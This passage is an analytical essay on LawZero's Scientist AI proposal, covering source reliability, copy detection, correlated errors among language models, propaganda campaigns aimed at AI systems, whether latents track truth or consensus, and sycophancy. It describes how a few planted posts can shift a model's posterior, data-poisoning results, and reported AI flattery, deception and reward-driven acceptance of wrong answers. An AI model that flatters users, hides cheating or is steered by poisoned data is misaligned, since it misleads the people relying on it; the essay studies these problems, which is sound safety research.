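| Laboratory's accuracy | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Hospital's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Magazine's accuracy | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Probability that a drug works if all three praise it | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| The same, with unlimited sources in agreement | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The match is exact because half the drugs work. If only 30% did, the opinion would favour 38% of them, and a reader who knew the true share could notice the difference. Otherwise, more reports would not help, and neither would assuming that sources are right more often than not. That assumption ruled out the flipped solution, but these sources are usually right in both cases.

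Testing ten drugs that all three sources praise would help show whether the sources observe the truth or repeat a common opinion. The probability that all ten work is 0.91 if the sources observe the truth, but only 0.10 if they repeat the opinion. A single failure favours the common-opinion explanation by about 22 to 1. As before, we can apply these results to the other 190 drugs only if the sources are equally reliable on those.

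### Finding copies through their mistakes

Two students who both give the right answer in an exam may simply have studied. If they both give the same strange wrong answer, one of them probably copied. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this idea into a method for finding websites that copy from one another. (Dong later worked on Google's scoring of websites by accuracy.)

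For any two sources, their method counts the items on which both give the same true value (k<sub>t</sub>), the same false value (k<sub>f</sub>) or different values (k<sub>d</sub>). Written as odds, their formula is:

Odds of copying = [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [1 + cε ÷ (1 − ε)]<sup>k<sub>t</sub></sup> × [cn ÷ ε + 1 − c]<sup>k<sub>f</sub></sup> × [1 − c]<sup>k<sub>d</sub></sup>

Here α is the prior probability that one of the two sources copies from the other, c is the share of a copier's entries that are copied, ε is the error rate of an independent entry, and n is the number of possible wrong answers. In a test on booksellers, Dong and colleagues set α = 0.2, c = 0.8, ε = 0.2 and n = 100. Then each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 400, and each difference divides them by 5.

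Their example has five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. One source is right about all five. Another is wrong about three, and two more copied nearly everything from it, so a simple vote gets those three wrong. With the bookseller settings, the formula gives a probability of copying close to 1 for two sources that share the three errors. The probability is only about 0.02 for the accurate source and the one remaining source, which agree on three true values and differ on the other two.

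The formula requires knowing which values are false, and identifying those requires knowing who copied. The method therefore alternates between estimating the two, much as Dawid and Skene's alternates between estimating truth and reliability. The method weights a copier's vote by the probability that the copier found the value independently, which is 0.2 with these settings.

The bookseller data contained 24,364 listings from 877 online shops. Dong and colleagues checked each method's results for 100 books against the authors' names on the covers. Majority voting was right for 71 books, and allowing for copying raised this to 83. The full method, which also allowed for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings, was right for 89. Frequently copied shops were not especially reliable. Voting among only the ten most copied shops gave the right authors for 58% of the books.

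The method works less well for a question like whether C lowers blood pressure, which has only one wrong answer. With n at 1, a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 4.2 instead of 400. Reports on C contain other details that could reveal copying, such as a misprinted dose, but a campaign can vary those. A widespread misconception is also poor evidence of copying, because people can acquire it independently. If every source repeats the same false opinion, the method will classify the opinion as true and count each shared falsehood as a shared true value.

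Dong and colleagues also simulated groups of sources that tried to make the method accept a false value. Groups whose members copied everything from one another failed, even with 1,000 members against 25 ordinary sources. But four sources were enough to falsify one value if they were accurate about everything else and did not copy all their entries. Falsifying five values took more than 700 such sources. A firm that lied only about its most profitable drug would therefore be more likely to succeed than one that lied about several.

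### How much a majority is worth

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a large enough jury will almost certainly reach the right verdict by majority vote if each juror is right more often than not and the jurors err independently. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 jurors is right about 98% of the time.

Later versions of the theorem allow for correlated errors. A majority can still do better than one juror, but adding jurors may no longer bring it close to certainty. In the common-opinion example, a majority can't do much better than 80% however many sources there are, because it ends up agreeing with the common opinion.

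A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, apply it to language models that act as judges:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges, ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, and n<sub>eff</sub> is the equivalent number of independent judges. No matter how large n is, n<sub>eff</sub> never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ. If every source matched the common opinion 90% of the time, ρ would be about 0.53, so even a million sources would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The formula describes how precisely the judges' average error rate can be estimated, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

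The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more often than the pairwise correlation would suggest. On those questions, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have found the right one.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

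Another method lets an informed minority overrule a mistaken majority. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. The people who said no were about as confident as those who said yes, so weighting votes by confidence did not correct the mistake.

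Prelec and colleagues therefore also asked everyone to predict how other people would vote. They chose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that got more votes than people predicted. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them. People who said no knew about the common mistake and expected to be in the minority. "No" got more votes than predicted, and it was the right answer.

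To explain why this works, the paper describes two possible worlds. If Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of people say yes, and if it is, 90% do. People know these percentages but not which world they are in. Suppose they start by considering both worlds equally likely, and each person treats their own inclination as evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone inclined to say yes assigns a probability of 0.6 to Philadelphia being the capital and predicts that 78% will say yes. Someone inclined to say no assigns a probability of 0.2 and predicts 66%. The average prediction is about 73%, but only 60% say yes.

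Votes and confidence alone could not have determined the right answer. Prelec and colleagues constructed two cases in which two-thirds of people say yes, with identical levels of confidence, but the right answer is yes in one case and no in the other. The cases differ in what people would have said if the facts had been different, and people's predictions of how others will answer provide information about that.

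The researchers tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer for state capitals but only 14% fewer for general knowledge. The art questions show how voting can count shared information repeatedly. Most people know that expensive works are rare, so they guess a low price for an unfamiliar work. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time.

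For compound C, the method would need some people who knew about the manufacturer's failed trials and knew that most doctors had not heard of them. It would fail if the company had hidden the trials from everyone. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong, and that people could manipulate the result by giving dishonest predictions. Training text also rarely includes people's predictions of how others will answer, although a phrase such as "contrary to what most doctors think" provides some of the same information.

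### Errors that language models share

Language models now write some of the text that later models will learn from. If ten websites use the same model to write about C, a contextualizing program may record ten sources when there is only one. Even if the websites use different models, their errors will probably not be independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set with more possible answers, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but that explained only part of the overlap. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the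 same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes are similar to their own. For instance, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model's answers correct 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

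Newer models also share errors. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models were equivalent to about 3.5. Some of the shared errors may be correct answers that a faulty answer key marked wrong. Adjusting for how difficult each question was for the smaller models barely changed the correlation among the leading models.

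Polling several models therefore has mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling did not consistently improve truthfulness on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation of a single answer.

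*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports better results on reasoning problems. When a model proposed 12 solutions to each problem, agreement with other models was the best available way to choose among them. The paper attributes this to the models' errors being less correlated. Agreement is less informative about common misconceptions and yes-or-no claims like "C works", where wrong answers tend to coincide.

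### A flood of flat-Earth text

LawZero argues that contextualization would protect a model from a campaign to fill the internet with falsehoods. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on it would learn to repeat them, and every additional copy would make the problem worse. They argue that with contextualized data, each copy would only improve how the model represents the people who make the claim, and would not necessarily raise the probability it assigns to the claim.

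This is right about what the model must accept from the records, because somebody did post the claim. But LawZero also requires the model to consider "the Earth is flat" as a possible cause of each post, so every post is potential evidence that it's true. The flood of posts will leave the model's answer unchanged only if the model has learned that the posts are worthless as evidence, or that they all come from the same campaign.

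The claim that the Earth is flat is an easy case because so much other data conflicts with it. For compound C, there may be no measurements to expose a coordinated campaign of false claims.

Suppose several posts say that C works. The model assigns a 99% prior probability to the posts coming from independent authors, each as reliable as the university laboratory, and 1% to them coming from a single campaign that would praise C whether or not it works. The prior probability that C works is 0.3, as before.

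| Posts, all favourable | Probability of a campaign | Probability that C works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.30 |

LawZero's claim holds at the bottom of the table. Honest authors make mistakes, so a hundred of them would almost never agree completely. When a hundred posts do agree completely, the model identifies them as a campaign. But a campaign of four posts is very successful, and a larger one could also succeed if it imitated the disagreements among honest authors.

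The model must also be able to consider that the posts may come from a campaign. If it assumed that all authors were independent, the 100 posts would make it practically certain that C works. Large numbers of posts also magnify small mistakes about reliability. A hundred posts with a likelihood ratio of 1.04 each, like the manufacturer's praise, would together raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.96. If the correct ratio were 1, the probability should have stayed at 0.3.

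### Campaigns aimed at AI systems

Some campaigns already seem to target AI systems. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the monitoring organisation NewsGuard reported in early 2025 that a Russian network called Pravda was filling the web with Kremlin narratives so that language models would repeat them.

InternetUA also describes a study in which the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five AI models. The questions concerned claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their source. Only 52% explicitly rejected them.

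Models appear to be most vulnerable on data voids, which are subjects that few reliable sources cover. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects. About 70% of each model's 128 answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. The researchers chose subjects where they expected trouble, so this is not the rate for ordinary questions. But the result fits the table above, where a few posts are persuasive if nobody else has written about the subject.

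These studies don't establish that propaganda has changed what models learn in training. Many AI assistants search the web before they answer, and may find the propaganda there. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers from four assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. An assistant can also cite a source without endorsing it.

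In controlled experiments, other researchers have added harmful text to training data and found that a small amount can change how a language model behaves. This suggests that a falsehood can have an effect without dominating the training data. The experiments used ordinary language models, so they don't show whether contextualization would help.

### LawZero's defences

When a questioner raised data poisoning after his 2025 talk, Bengio pointed to the source records and to secure data collection. He also thought much of the danger comes from language models confusing instructions with data. His design uses different syntax for the two. If a web page tells the reader to do something, the model learns only that somebody wrote that instruction.

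That should help against hidden commands, but a false claim about C doesn't need to contain one. Even careful records can show that a post came from a particular website without showing that the same company runs a hundred others. Dates and shared mistakes could help expose the connection, if the model checks for one.

Direct measurements are a stronger defence, because a campaign of posts can't change a patient's blood pressure. The model treats factual observations as certain, so even a few could outweigh many reports. That would also give a manufacturer a reason to pass off a fabricated measurement as a factual observation.

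Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has selected the training data adversarially, and in particular that nobody has chosen it so that the resulting posterior would cause harm when people use the system. They think this would be difficult to do, especially with contextualized data, and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they do not analyze such attacks.

The safety theorem compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the truth. If four planted posts raised the posterior for C from 0.3 to 0.97, a Predictor that output 0.97 would match its training target exactly.

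## Whether the inferred fact is the truth or a human consensus

LawZero's training target can be wrong about compound C even if nobody plants falsehoods, because the doctors who write about C may be honest, careful and all mistaken in the same way. LawZero's rule makes the model include "compound C lowers blood pressure" among its explanations for their reports, and Bengio and colleagues expect this variable to track the drug's effect on patients. Under the ELK objection, it might track what doctors think instead.

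### Two variables that fit one name

The rival hypothesis is that a latent named "x is true" comes to represent "informed people would conclude x". We can call this a consensus latent. The probability the model gives to "compound C lowers blood pressure" would then match what informed people would conclude, rather than the drug's actual effect, and would change with new evidence as their conclusion would.

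A model with a consensus latent could still distinguish facts from what people say. It might give a probability of 0.96 that the manufacturer will praise C and only 0.31 that C works, since informed people also discount press releases. Such a model resembles the human simulator in the vault example, except that it would have learned how people settle such questions from the records alone, without anyone grading its answers.

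If the informed people had all the model's records and reasoned perfectly, their conclusion would be the posterior, and the two hypotheses would agree. The hypotheses differ on questions where people have seen less evidence than the model or reasoned worse about it. A more capable system would also be most useful on those questions.

LawZero's assumption that factual latents dominate the best explanations does not exclude a consensus latent, because it counts specialists' beliefs as facts too.

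Opinion also affects the text more directly than truth does. Doctors write what they believe, so given their shared belief, the drug's actual effect doesn't help predict their reports. In the earlier example, half the drugs worked and medical opinion was right about 80% of them. If five sources each report that opinion correctly 90% of the time, a model that predicts their reports from the opinion gives a probability of about 0.30 that all five praise a drug, compared with about 0.11 for a model that predicts them from the drug's effect with independent errors. These figures, and the later ones about C and similar drugs, are invented for illustration.

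### What the compression argument can settle

Bengio and colleagues answer with an argument from compression. The hypothesis about C and people's claims about C use the same words, so the shortest description of the data gives those words the same meaning in both. A latent with a different, hidden meaning makes the description longer, and is favored only if its better predictions of the records outweigh the added length.

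The argument is most convincing where measurements contradict the consensus. Suppose medical opinion is wrong about one widely praised drug in five, and three trials of such a drug all find no effect. Each trial gives the right result 99% of the time. A model with a variable for the drug's effect gives this outcome a probability of about 0.19, because the trials would almost certainly agree if opinion were wrong. A model with only a variable for medical opinion treats the three results as independent and gives them a probability of about 0.009. The results are therefore about 22 times more probable under the model with a variable for the effect. The trial records also use the words "lowers blood pressure", which can serve as the name of that variable.

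Measurements agree with the consensus on most well-established facts, and in those cases they cannot show whether the factual label refers to the truth or to the consensus. If the builders accept general statements such as "The Earth orbits the Sun" as factual observations once experts agree on them, expert agreement will predict the factual label perfectly. Adding more such statements would support both meanings equally.

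Many questions have no measurement to settle them. Bengio cited what people want and much of psychology and history as examples in a May 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. For an untested drug such as C, LawZero can still appeal to how language works. If "lowers blood pressure" refers to patients' readings for a thousand tested drugs, then under the simplest rule it means the same thing for C.

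That is a strong reply to the idea that the latent means consensus everywhere. It is weaker against a mixed meaning, in which the words follow measurements where they exist and informed opinion where they don't. This exception adds a fixed penalty, however many drugs it covers, and better predictions could outweigh that penalty because opinion predicts the reports on untested drugs better than the drugs' effects do. The mixed meaning loses this advantage if the model has a separate variable for opinion. LawZero's rule allows the Explainer to propose "most specialists believe C works" but does not require it, and requiring it would be an easy precaution.

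A toy experiment gives the compression argument some support. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on synthetic data. The network first memorised facts and then developed an internal representation that separated true statements from false ones. The paper suggests that the network infers truth as a latent variable, and its explanation does not rely on particular words being more common in truthful text. But the network memorised the facts first, and a network would presumably memorise a falsehood the same way if nearly every text repeated it.

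### Whether the impossibility theorem applies

Friedl and colleagues intend their impossibility theorem to cover the Scientist AI too, but the theorem assumes a training method that, as far as the developers know, could produce any capable system. Their example of a method that is not indifferent is one that stops training only when the system passes a capability threshold.

LawZero's objective is similarly selective, reaching zero only for a Predictor that matches the posterior on every question in a fixed set, including questions that no person can answer. If a direct reporter and a system with a consensus latent give different probabilities that C works, at most one can have a perfect score. The objective also has no evaluator whose verdicts a system could learn to copy. The theorem therefore does not apply to the design as written.

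The worry behind it still applies to anything LawZero builds. In practice, training stops short of a perfect score, and two Predictors that disagree about C can have the same small overall error. Nobody can compute the posterior for C exactly, so the developers might not know which Predictor they had. This is very close to what Friedl and colleagues mean by indifference.

An appendix to their paper discusses scoring rules that reward a forecaster most, on average, for reporting the probability the forecaster actually believes. LawZero's use of probabilities helps here because no such rule exists for the single best guesses that Friedl and colleagues study. But a scoring rule can be applied only once the outcome is known. Meteorologists can score a forecast of rain the next day, whereas no record will show whether an untested drug works. LawZero's objective can score that answer only indirectly,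 by how well it fits the records and the prior.

### Two priors that fit the same records

A perfect score guarantees only that the Predictor matches the posterior, and the posterior depends on the prior. Suppose the records contain specialists' opinions about many drugs, half of which work. They also contain trial results for some of the drugs, but not for C. The trials are always right, the specialists are right about 80% of drugs, and they favour C. Now consider two priors, which do not come from LawZero:

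- Under the effect prior, "this drug lowers blood pressure" is true exactly when the drug lowers patients' readings.
- Under the consensus prior, the same holds for tested drugs, but for an untested drug the statement is true exactly when specialists believe it.

Both priors describe the same drugs, patients and specialists, so they give every record the same probability. Both also give a 0.80 probability that patients' readings will fall if someone tests C. But the posterior probability of "C lowers blood pressure" is 0.80 under the effect prior and 1.00 under the consensus prior. A Predictor that gave either answer would get a perfect score under the corresponding prior, and would be honest in LawZero's sense.

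Testing C would not reveal which prior the builders had used. Once there is a trial result, the statement follows it under both priors.

LawZero requires the prior to give some probability to every causal model, so a real prior would include both versions. If it halves a model's weight for each extra bit of description, the answer depends on which version is shorter:

| Length of the consensus version | Its share of the weight | Posterior for "C lowers blood pressure" | Probability that readings fall if someone tests C |
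|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 bits longer | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The same | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 bits shorter | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

More data of the same kind would leave these weights unchanged. In most programming languages the effect version would probably be shorter, because the consensus version needs an exception for untested drugs. But the difference might be small, because a good model already has a variable for specialists' opinions, and making the words refer to it would take few extra bits.

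Bengio and colleagues intend the prior to be neutral in the sense that a hypothesis should not gain or lose weight because of what would happen if people used the resulting Predictor. A prior could meet that condition and still favour either version. They also require the data to reveal, in the limit, everything that observable variables could reveal about the correct causal model. That would exclude the consensus version only if the data eventually settled what an untested statement refers to, and no record in the example settles this.

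### Confident answers and withheld knowledge

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, presents the design as a way of addressing ELK. Bengio made a weaker claim in his 2025 talk. He described a system that classifies statements as true, false or unknown, depending on whether the probability it assigns them is close to 1, close to 0 or in between. It would learn from statements that people know to be true or false, such as proven theorems.

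In the worst case, Bengio said, the system would report only what humans would say can be deduced, and answer "unknown" about anything else it could deduce by better methods. The user would then learn nothing from an "unknown", but could trust a confident "true" or "false" if the system had enough data and computation.

That worst case is a form of the consensus hypothesis, and it is mild only if people are right about what can be deduced. A system that copied their judgement would also confidently label a flawed proof as valid if everyone had accepted it.

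The July 2026 paper calls the property epistemic caution and defines it by comparison with the posterior. Let Q be the Predictor's answer to a question, P<sub>n</sub> the posterior, and ρ a small number. The Predictor fails on the question in either of these cases:

- Q > 1 − ρ/2, but P<sub>n</sub> < 1 − ρ
- Q < ρ/2, but P<sub>n</sub> > ρ

When ρ is 0.1, an answer above 0.95 is a failure if the posterior is below 0.90. If the posterior for C is 0.79, an answer of 0.97 is a failure, but answers of 0.90 or 0.50 are not. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures among the questions people ask falls to zero as training continues.

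In every failure, the answer and the posterior differ by more than ρ/2. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior, meaning that a tolerance δ<sub>t</sub> shrinks to zero during training, and so does the share of questions where the gap between answer and posterior is larger than δ<sub>t</sub>. Once δ<sub>t</sub> is below ρ/2, every failure has a gap larger than δ<sub>t</sub>, so the share of failures must also shrink to zero.

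The result depends almost entirely on the assumption, which covers the questions people will ask after training and already implies that large errors of every kind become rare. The proof adds only that overconfident answers are large errors.

The guarantee also concerns only the share of questions that get overconfident answers, so such answers may remain on unusual questions. Bengio and colleagues compare these answers to an established scientific theory that fails when an experiment tests it under new conditions. An unusual question could matter a great deal, and informed opinion may be no more reliable on it.

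A Predictor that answered 0.5 to every question would never violate epistemic caution, so LawZero's definition of accuracy also requires the answers to approach the posterior and to allow for the intended meaning of the question. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might make deductions in its hidden layers that never appear in its answers, and that this would not violate epistemic caution. If a network had computed that C was useless and still answered 0.5, it would satisfy epistemic caution, but the answer would omit what a patient most needed to know.

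Nobody can deduce from the reports whether C works, so Bengio proposes asking about the posterior instead. The prior and the records mathematically determine whether the posterior lies between 0.75 and 0.85, even if the calculation is too long for anyone to finish. If the Predictor's outputs are always within 0.03 of the posterior and it outputs 0.79, the posterior must be between 0.76 and 0.82. A user can then trust that the records and the prior support the number. But under the consensus prior, that number would be 1.00 for a drug with a one-in-five chance of failing.

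A shared misconception would also weaken LawZero's argument for using the Predictor as a guardrail, which relies on the idea that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, over 100 safety-critical turns with each. If 1% of otherwise similar Predictors misjudged any given turn, and the errors were independent, the share that misjudged all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But if informed people were wrong about what harms users, a single false belief could affect most of those turns. The theorem also measures harm using the posterior, so a Predictor that matched a mistaken posterior might not count as dangerous.

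### An objection about causes

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that no system can deduce the correct causal model without making causal assumptions or taking actions. For example, people who take a treatment, C, might have lower blood pressure because C works, or because people who seek treatment also exercise more. Records of who took C and their blood pressure could fit either explanation. One reply accepts the argument but says that useful assumptions are easy to find. It suggests assuming that causes generally precede effects and that humans are usually right when they use causal language.

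LawZero already builds in the assumption about time, because a cause in its models cannot come later than its effect. The assumption about language is riskier, since a prior that favours people's causal claims would pull the latent variable towards consensus. A further comment reaches a similar conclusion, describing the result as a "knowledge indexing AI" that could bring together causal ideas humans had written about but would not be a scientist.

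A system can learn more from other people's experiments than the objection implies. If doctors assign patients to C at random, the readings record the result of an action, and a model can use them without acting itself. The post concludes that LawZero will probably contribute something valuable "even if the plan as written can't work".

### Telling the two hypotheses apart

Reading the Explainer's output would reveal whether its explanations mention patients and trials or only doctors and companies, but a consensus latent would appear there under the same name as a factual one. Bengio and colleagues also suggest comparing the model's answers about a claim in factual syntax with its answers about what people say, which is more promising. In the example above, three questions would distinguish the two meanings:

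| Question | If the latent follows the drug's effect | If it follows informed opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Does C lower blood pressure? | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Do specialists believe that C lowers blood pressure? | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| If someone tests C, will patients' readings fall? | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A more thorough consensus latent could pass this test. Nobody has measured the future readings either, so the model might answer the question about them with what informed people would expect a trial to find. Christiano and colleagues raised the same difficulty about consistency checks in general.

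In his talk, Bengio suggested checking for changes in meaning by comparing the latents with an ordinary language model's output. This should detect a latent that has come to mean something unrelated to its name. It is much less likely to detect a latent that represents human consensus instead of the truth, because the ordinary model also learned from what people wrote.

Researchers could also check whether the answers depend on information that people lack. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. It also gives a counterexample, in which a reporter uses that state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. The reporter's answers would then vary with the state without revealing anything more about the world.

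Measurements withheld from training are a better test because they provide the right answers. For example, researchers could choose drugs that specialists favoured before any trial, regardless of how the trials turned out. They would remove the trial results and everything written afterwards from the training data, train the model on the rest, and ask it whether each drug works.

This test would need a group of drugs, because one wrong answer proves little. With the trial hidden, even the best estimate from the remaining evidence may agree with the specialists. If specialists are right about 80% of the drugs they favour, a latent that tracks the drugs' effects should give each a probability of about 0.80, and about 40 of 50 such drugs should work. Suppose the model gives 0.99 for each drug and ten of them fail. If its probabilities were right and the drugs were independent, the chance of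 at least ten failures would be less than one in ten billion.

A harder version would hide a measurement that contradicts the consensus but keep evidence that specialists overlooked, such as individual patients' readings from a badly analysed old trial. A latent that follows the drug's effect should move towards the hidden result, while one that follows informed opinion should stay close to the specialists' view.

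Removing every trace of a famous trial from real text would be hard, because later authors might mention that a drug had been withdrawn, or just stop recommending it. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a world, as Andreas did with his toy encyclopedia, and deciding which drugs work and which false beliefs most authors share. Even a good result would leave some doubt about questions that no measurement can answer directly, such as what the manufacturer intended, because researchers would have no hidden answer to compare with the model's.

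## Whether labelling text as speech removes inherited flattery and deceit

A system can have a good estimate of whether compound C works and still tell a worried patient what the patient hopes to hear. This is sycophancy. Language models also deceive people in other ways, such as by hiding that they cheated on a task. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to learn about flattery and deceit without practising either. Their plan includes contextualization, which turns a flattering remark into a record that somebody made it. How much this helps depends on how models come to flatter people.

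### Imitation and approval

In the September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces such behaviour to two stages of training. Developers first train a model to imitate text, and the patterns in that text carry some of the goals of the people who wrote it. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score. Some scores depend on whether human raters approve of an answer, or on whether another AI system predicts that they would. Bengio attributes sycophancy to these scores, because raters often prefer what they want to hear over what is true.

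Suppose a patient writes on a health forum that C has helped, and asks whether it really works. The other members want to be kind, so they say yes with probability 0.9 if C works and 0.8 if it does not. With the usual prior of 0.3 that C works, a model that imitates the forum will say yes 83% of the time, but that answer raises the probability that C works only to about 0.33. Now suppose raters approve of "yes, it works" 70% of the time and of "probably not" 50% of the time. A model trained to maximize approval will say yes to every patient, even if it has good evidence that C is useless. These figures, and the later ones about C, are illustrations.

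In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that people comparing two responses were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. This was early evidence that training on human approval contributes to sycophancy, but some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so approval was probably not the only cause.

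Later assistants have the same problem. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post by researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, describes a test using two-sided questions where the wrong answer was easier to argue for. Models did worse when the user first backed the wrong answer, even if the user gave no reason. They were also less likely to mention the better but less obvious arguments against it.

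The same post suggests that pretraining pushes models towards truth, while instruction tuning pushes them towards what people prefer. The researchers had language models judge how consistent other models' answers were, then compared these judgements with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. Larger judges matched the ratings better if they had only been pretrained, but less well if they had been tuned to follow instructions. This evidence is weak, because LMArena ratings also measure preference.

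The addition experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* is more direct, because the researchers set the rewards themselves and the models learned to accept nearly half of the users' wrong sums.

Imitating text can also have a large effect on a model's conduct, with no rater involved. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved ones reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment did not measure how much flattery comes from ordinary human writing.

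*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a similar result in other models. The training text contained reactions that reflected a belief about oneself, such as being worthless or capable. After training, the models chose that belief more often, even on kinds of test item the training had not covered. The effect was about as large when the researchers removed the test items most similar to the training data.

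### What each change to training would remove

Contextualization addresses imitation by turning each reply in the forum example into a record that a member told a patient that C works. The model still has to predict these records, which it can do by learning that forum members tend to be kind. When someone asks in factual syntax whether C works, the right answer is a probability of about 0.33. The members' kindness affects that answer only by making their replies weak evidence.

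Contextualization does not prevent flattery learned from raters' approval. If developers trained a Predictor on contextualized records and then rewarded it for answers that raters liked, it would learn to overstate the chances of outcomes patients hoped for. Bengio and colleagues therefore have a separate rule, called consequence invariance, that nothing in the training process may reward, rank or select a Predictor because of the effects of its answers.

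This rules out training on approval, along with less obvious kinds of selection. If a company trains two versions of the Predictor without any ratings, releases both, and keeps the one that leads to fewer complaints, it has still selected for approval. The rule does allow a model to learn about approval. Developers could record that patients liked hearing that C works, and include the record in a later Predictor's training data. That model would have to explain the patients' reaction but would not be rewarded for causing it again.

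A developer could stop training on approval without relabelling any text, but the resulting model would imitate the forum. Stopping could also make the model less truthful, since post-training seems to explain much of the chatbots' lead over base models on TruthfulQA. Raters sometimes reward flattery, but they also penalise many ordinary falsehoods. LawZero needs factual latents and measurements to discourage those falsehoods at least as well as raters do.

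### Models that learn from labels

LawZero has not published a test of contextualization, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary language models trained with labels. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tagged documents with random strings of characters. Documents with one tag helped the model answer its training questions, while documents with another tag did not. The researchers then trained the model on new documents, each with one of these tags. The model made more use of the new documents whose tag had previously marked helpful ones.

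This is close to what LawZero needs, because the model learned how much to rely on a source's new claims from that source's record. But the training questions had answers that showed which tag was helpful, and most text about compound C has no such answers.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a similar method for real web pages. The researchers put each page's address before its text for most of pretraining, then left the addresses out near the end of pretraining so that the model could work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster. Adding suitable source information to a prompt could also improve the finished model's performance and reduce harmful outputs.

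The faster training supports LawZero's view that source information helps a model interpret text. The reduction in harmful outputs is less relevant, because putting a respectable address in the prompt mainly changes whom the model imitates. If a medical journal had published the manufacturer's ghostwritten article, the journal's address would make the model more likely to repeat the article's claims.

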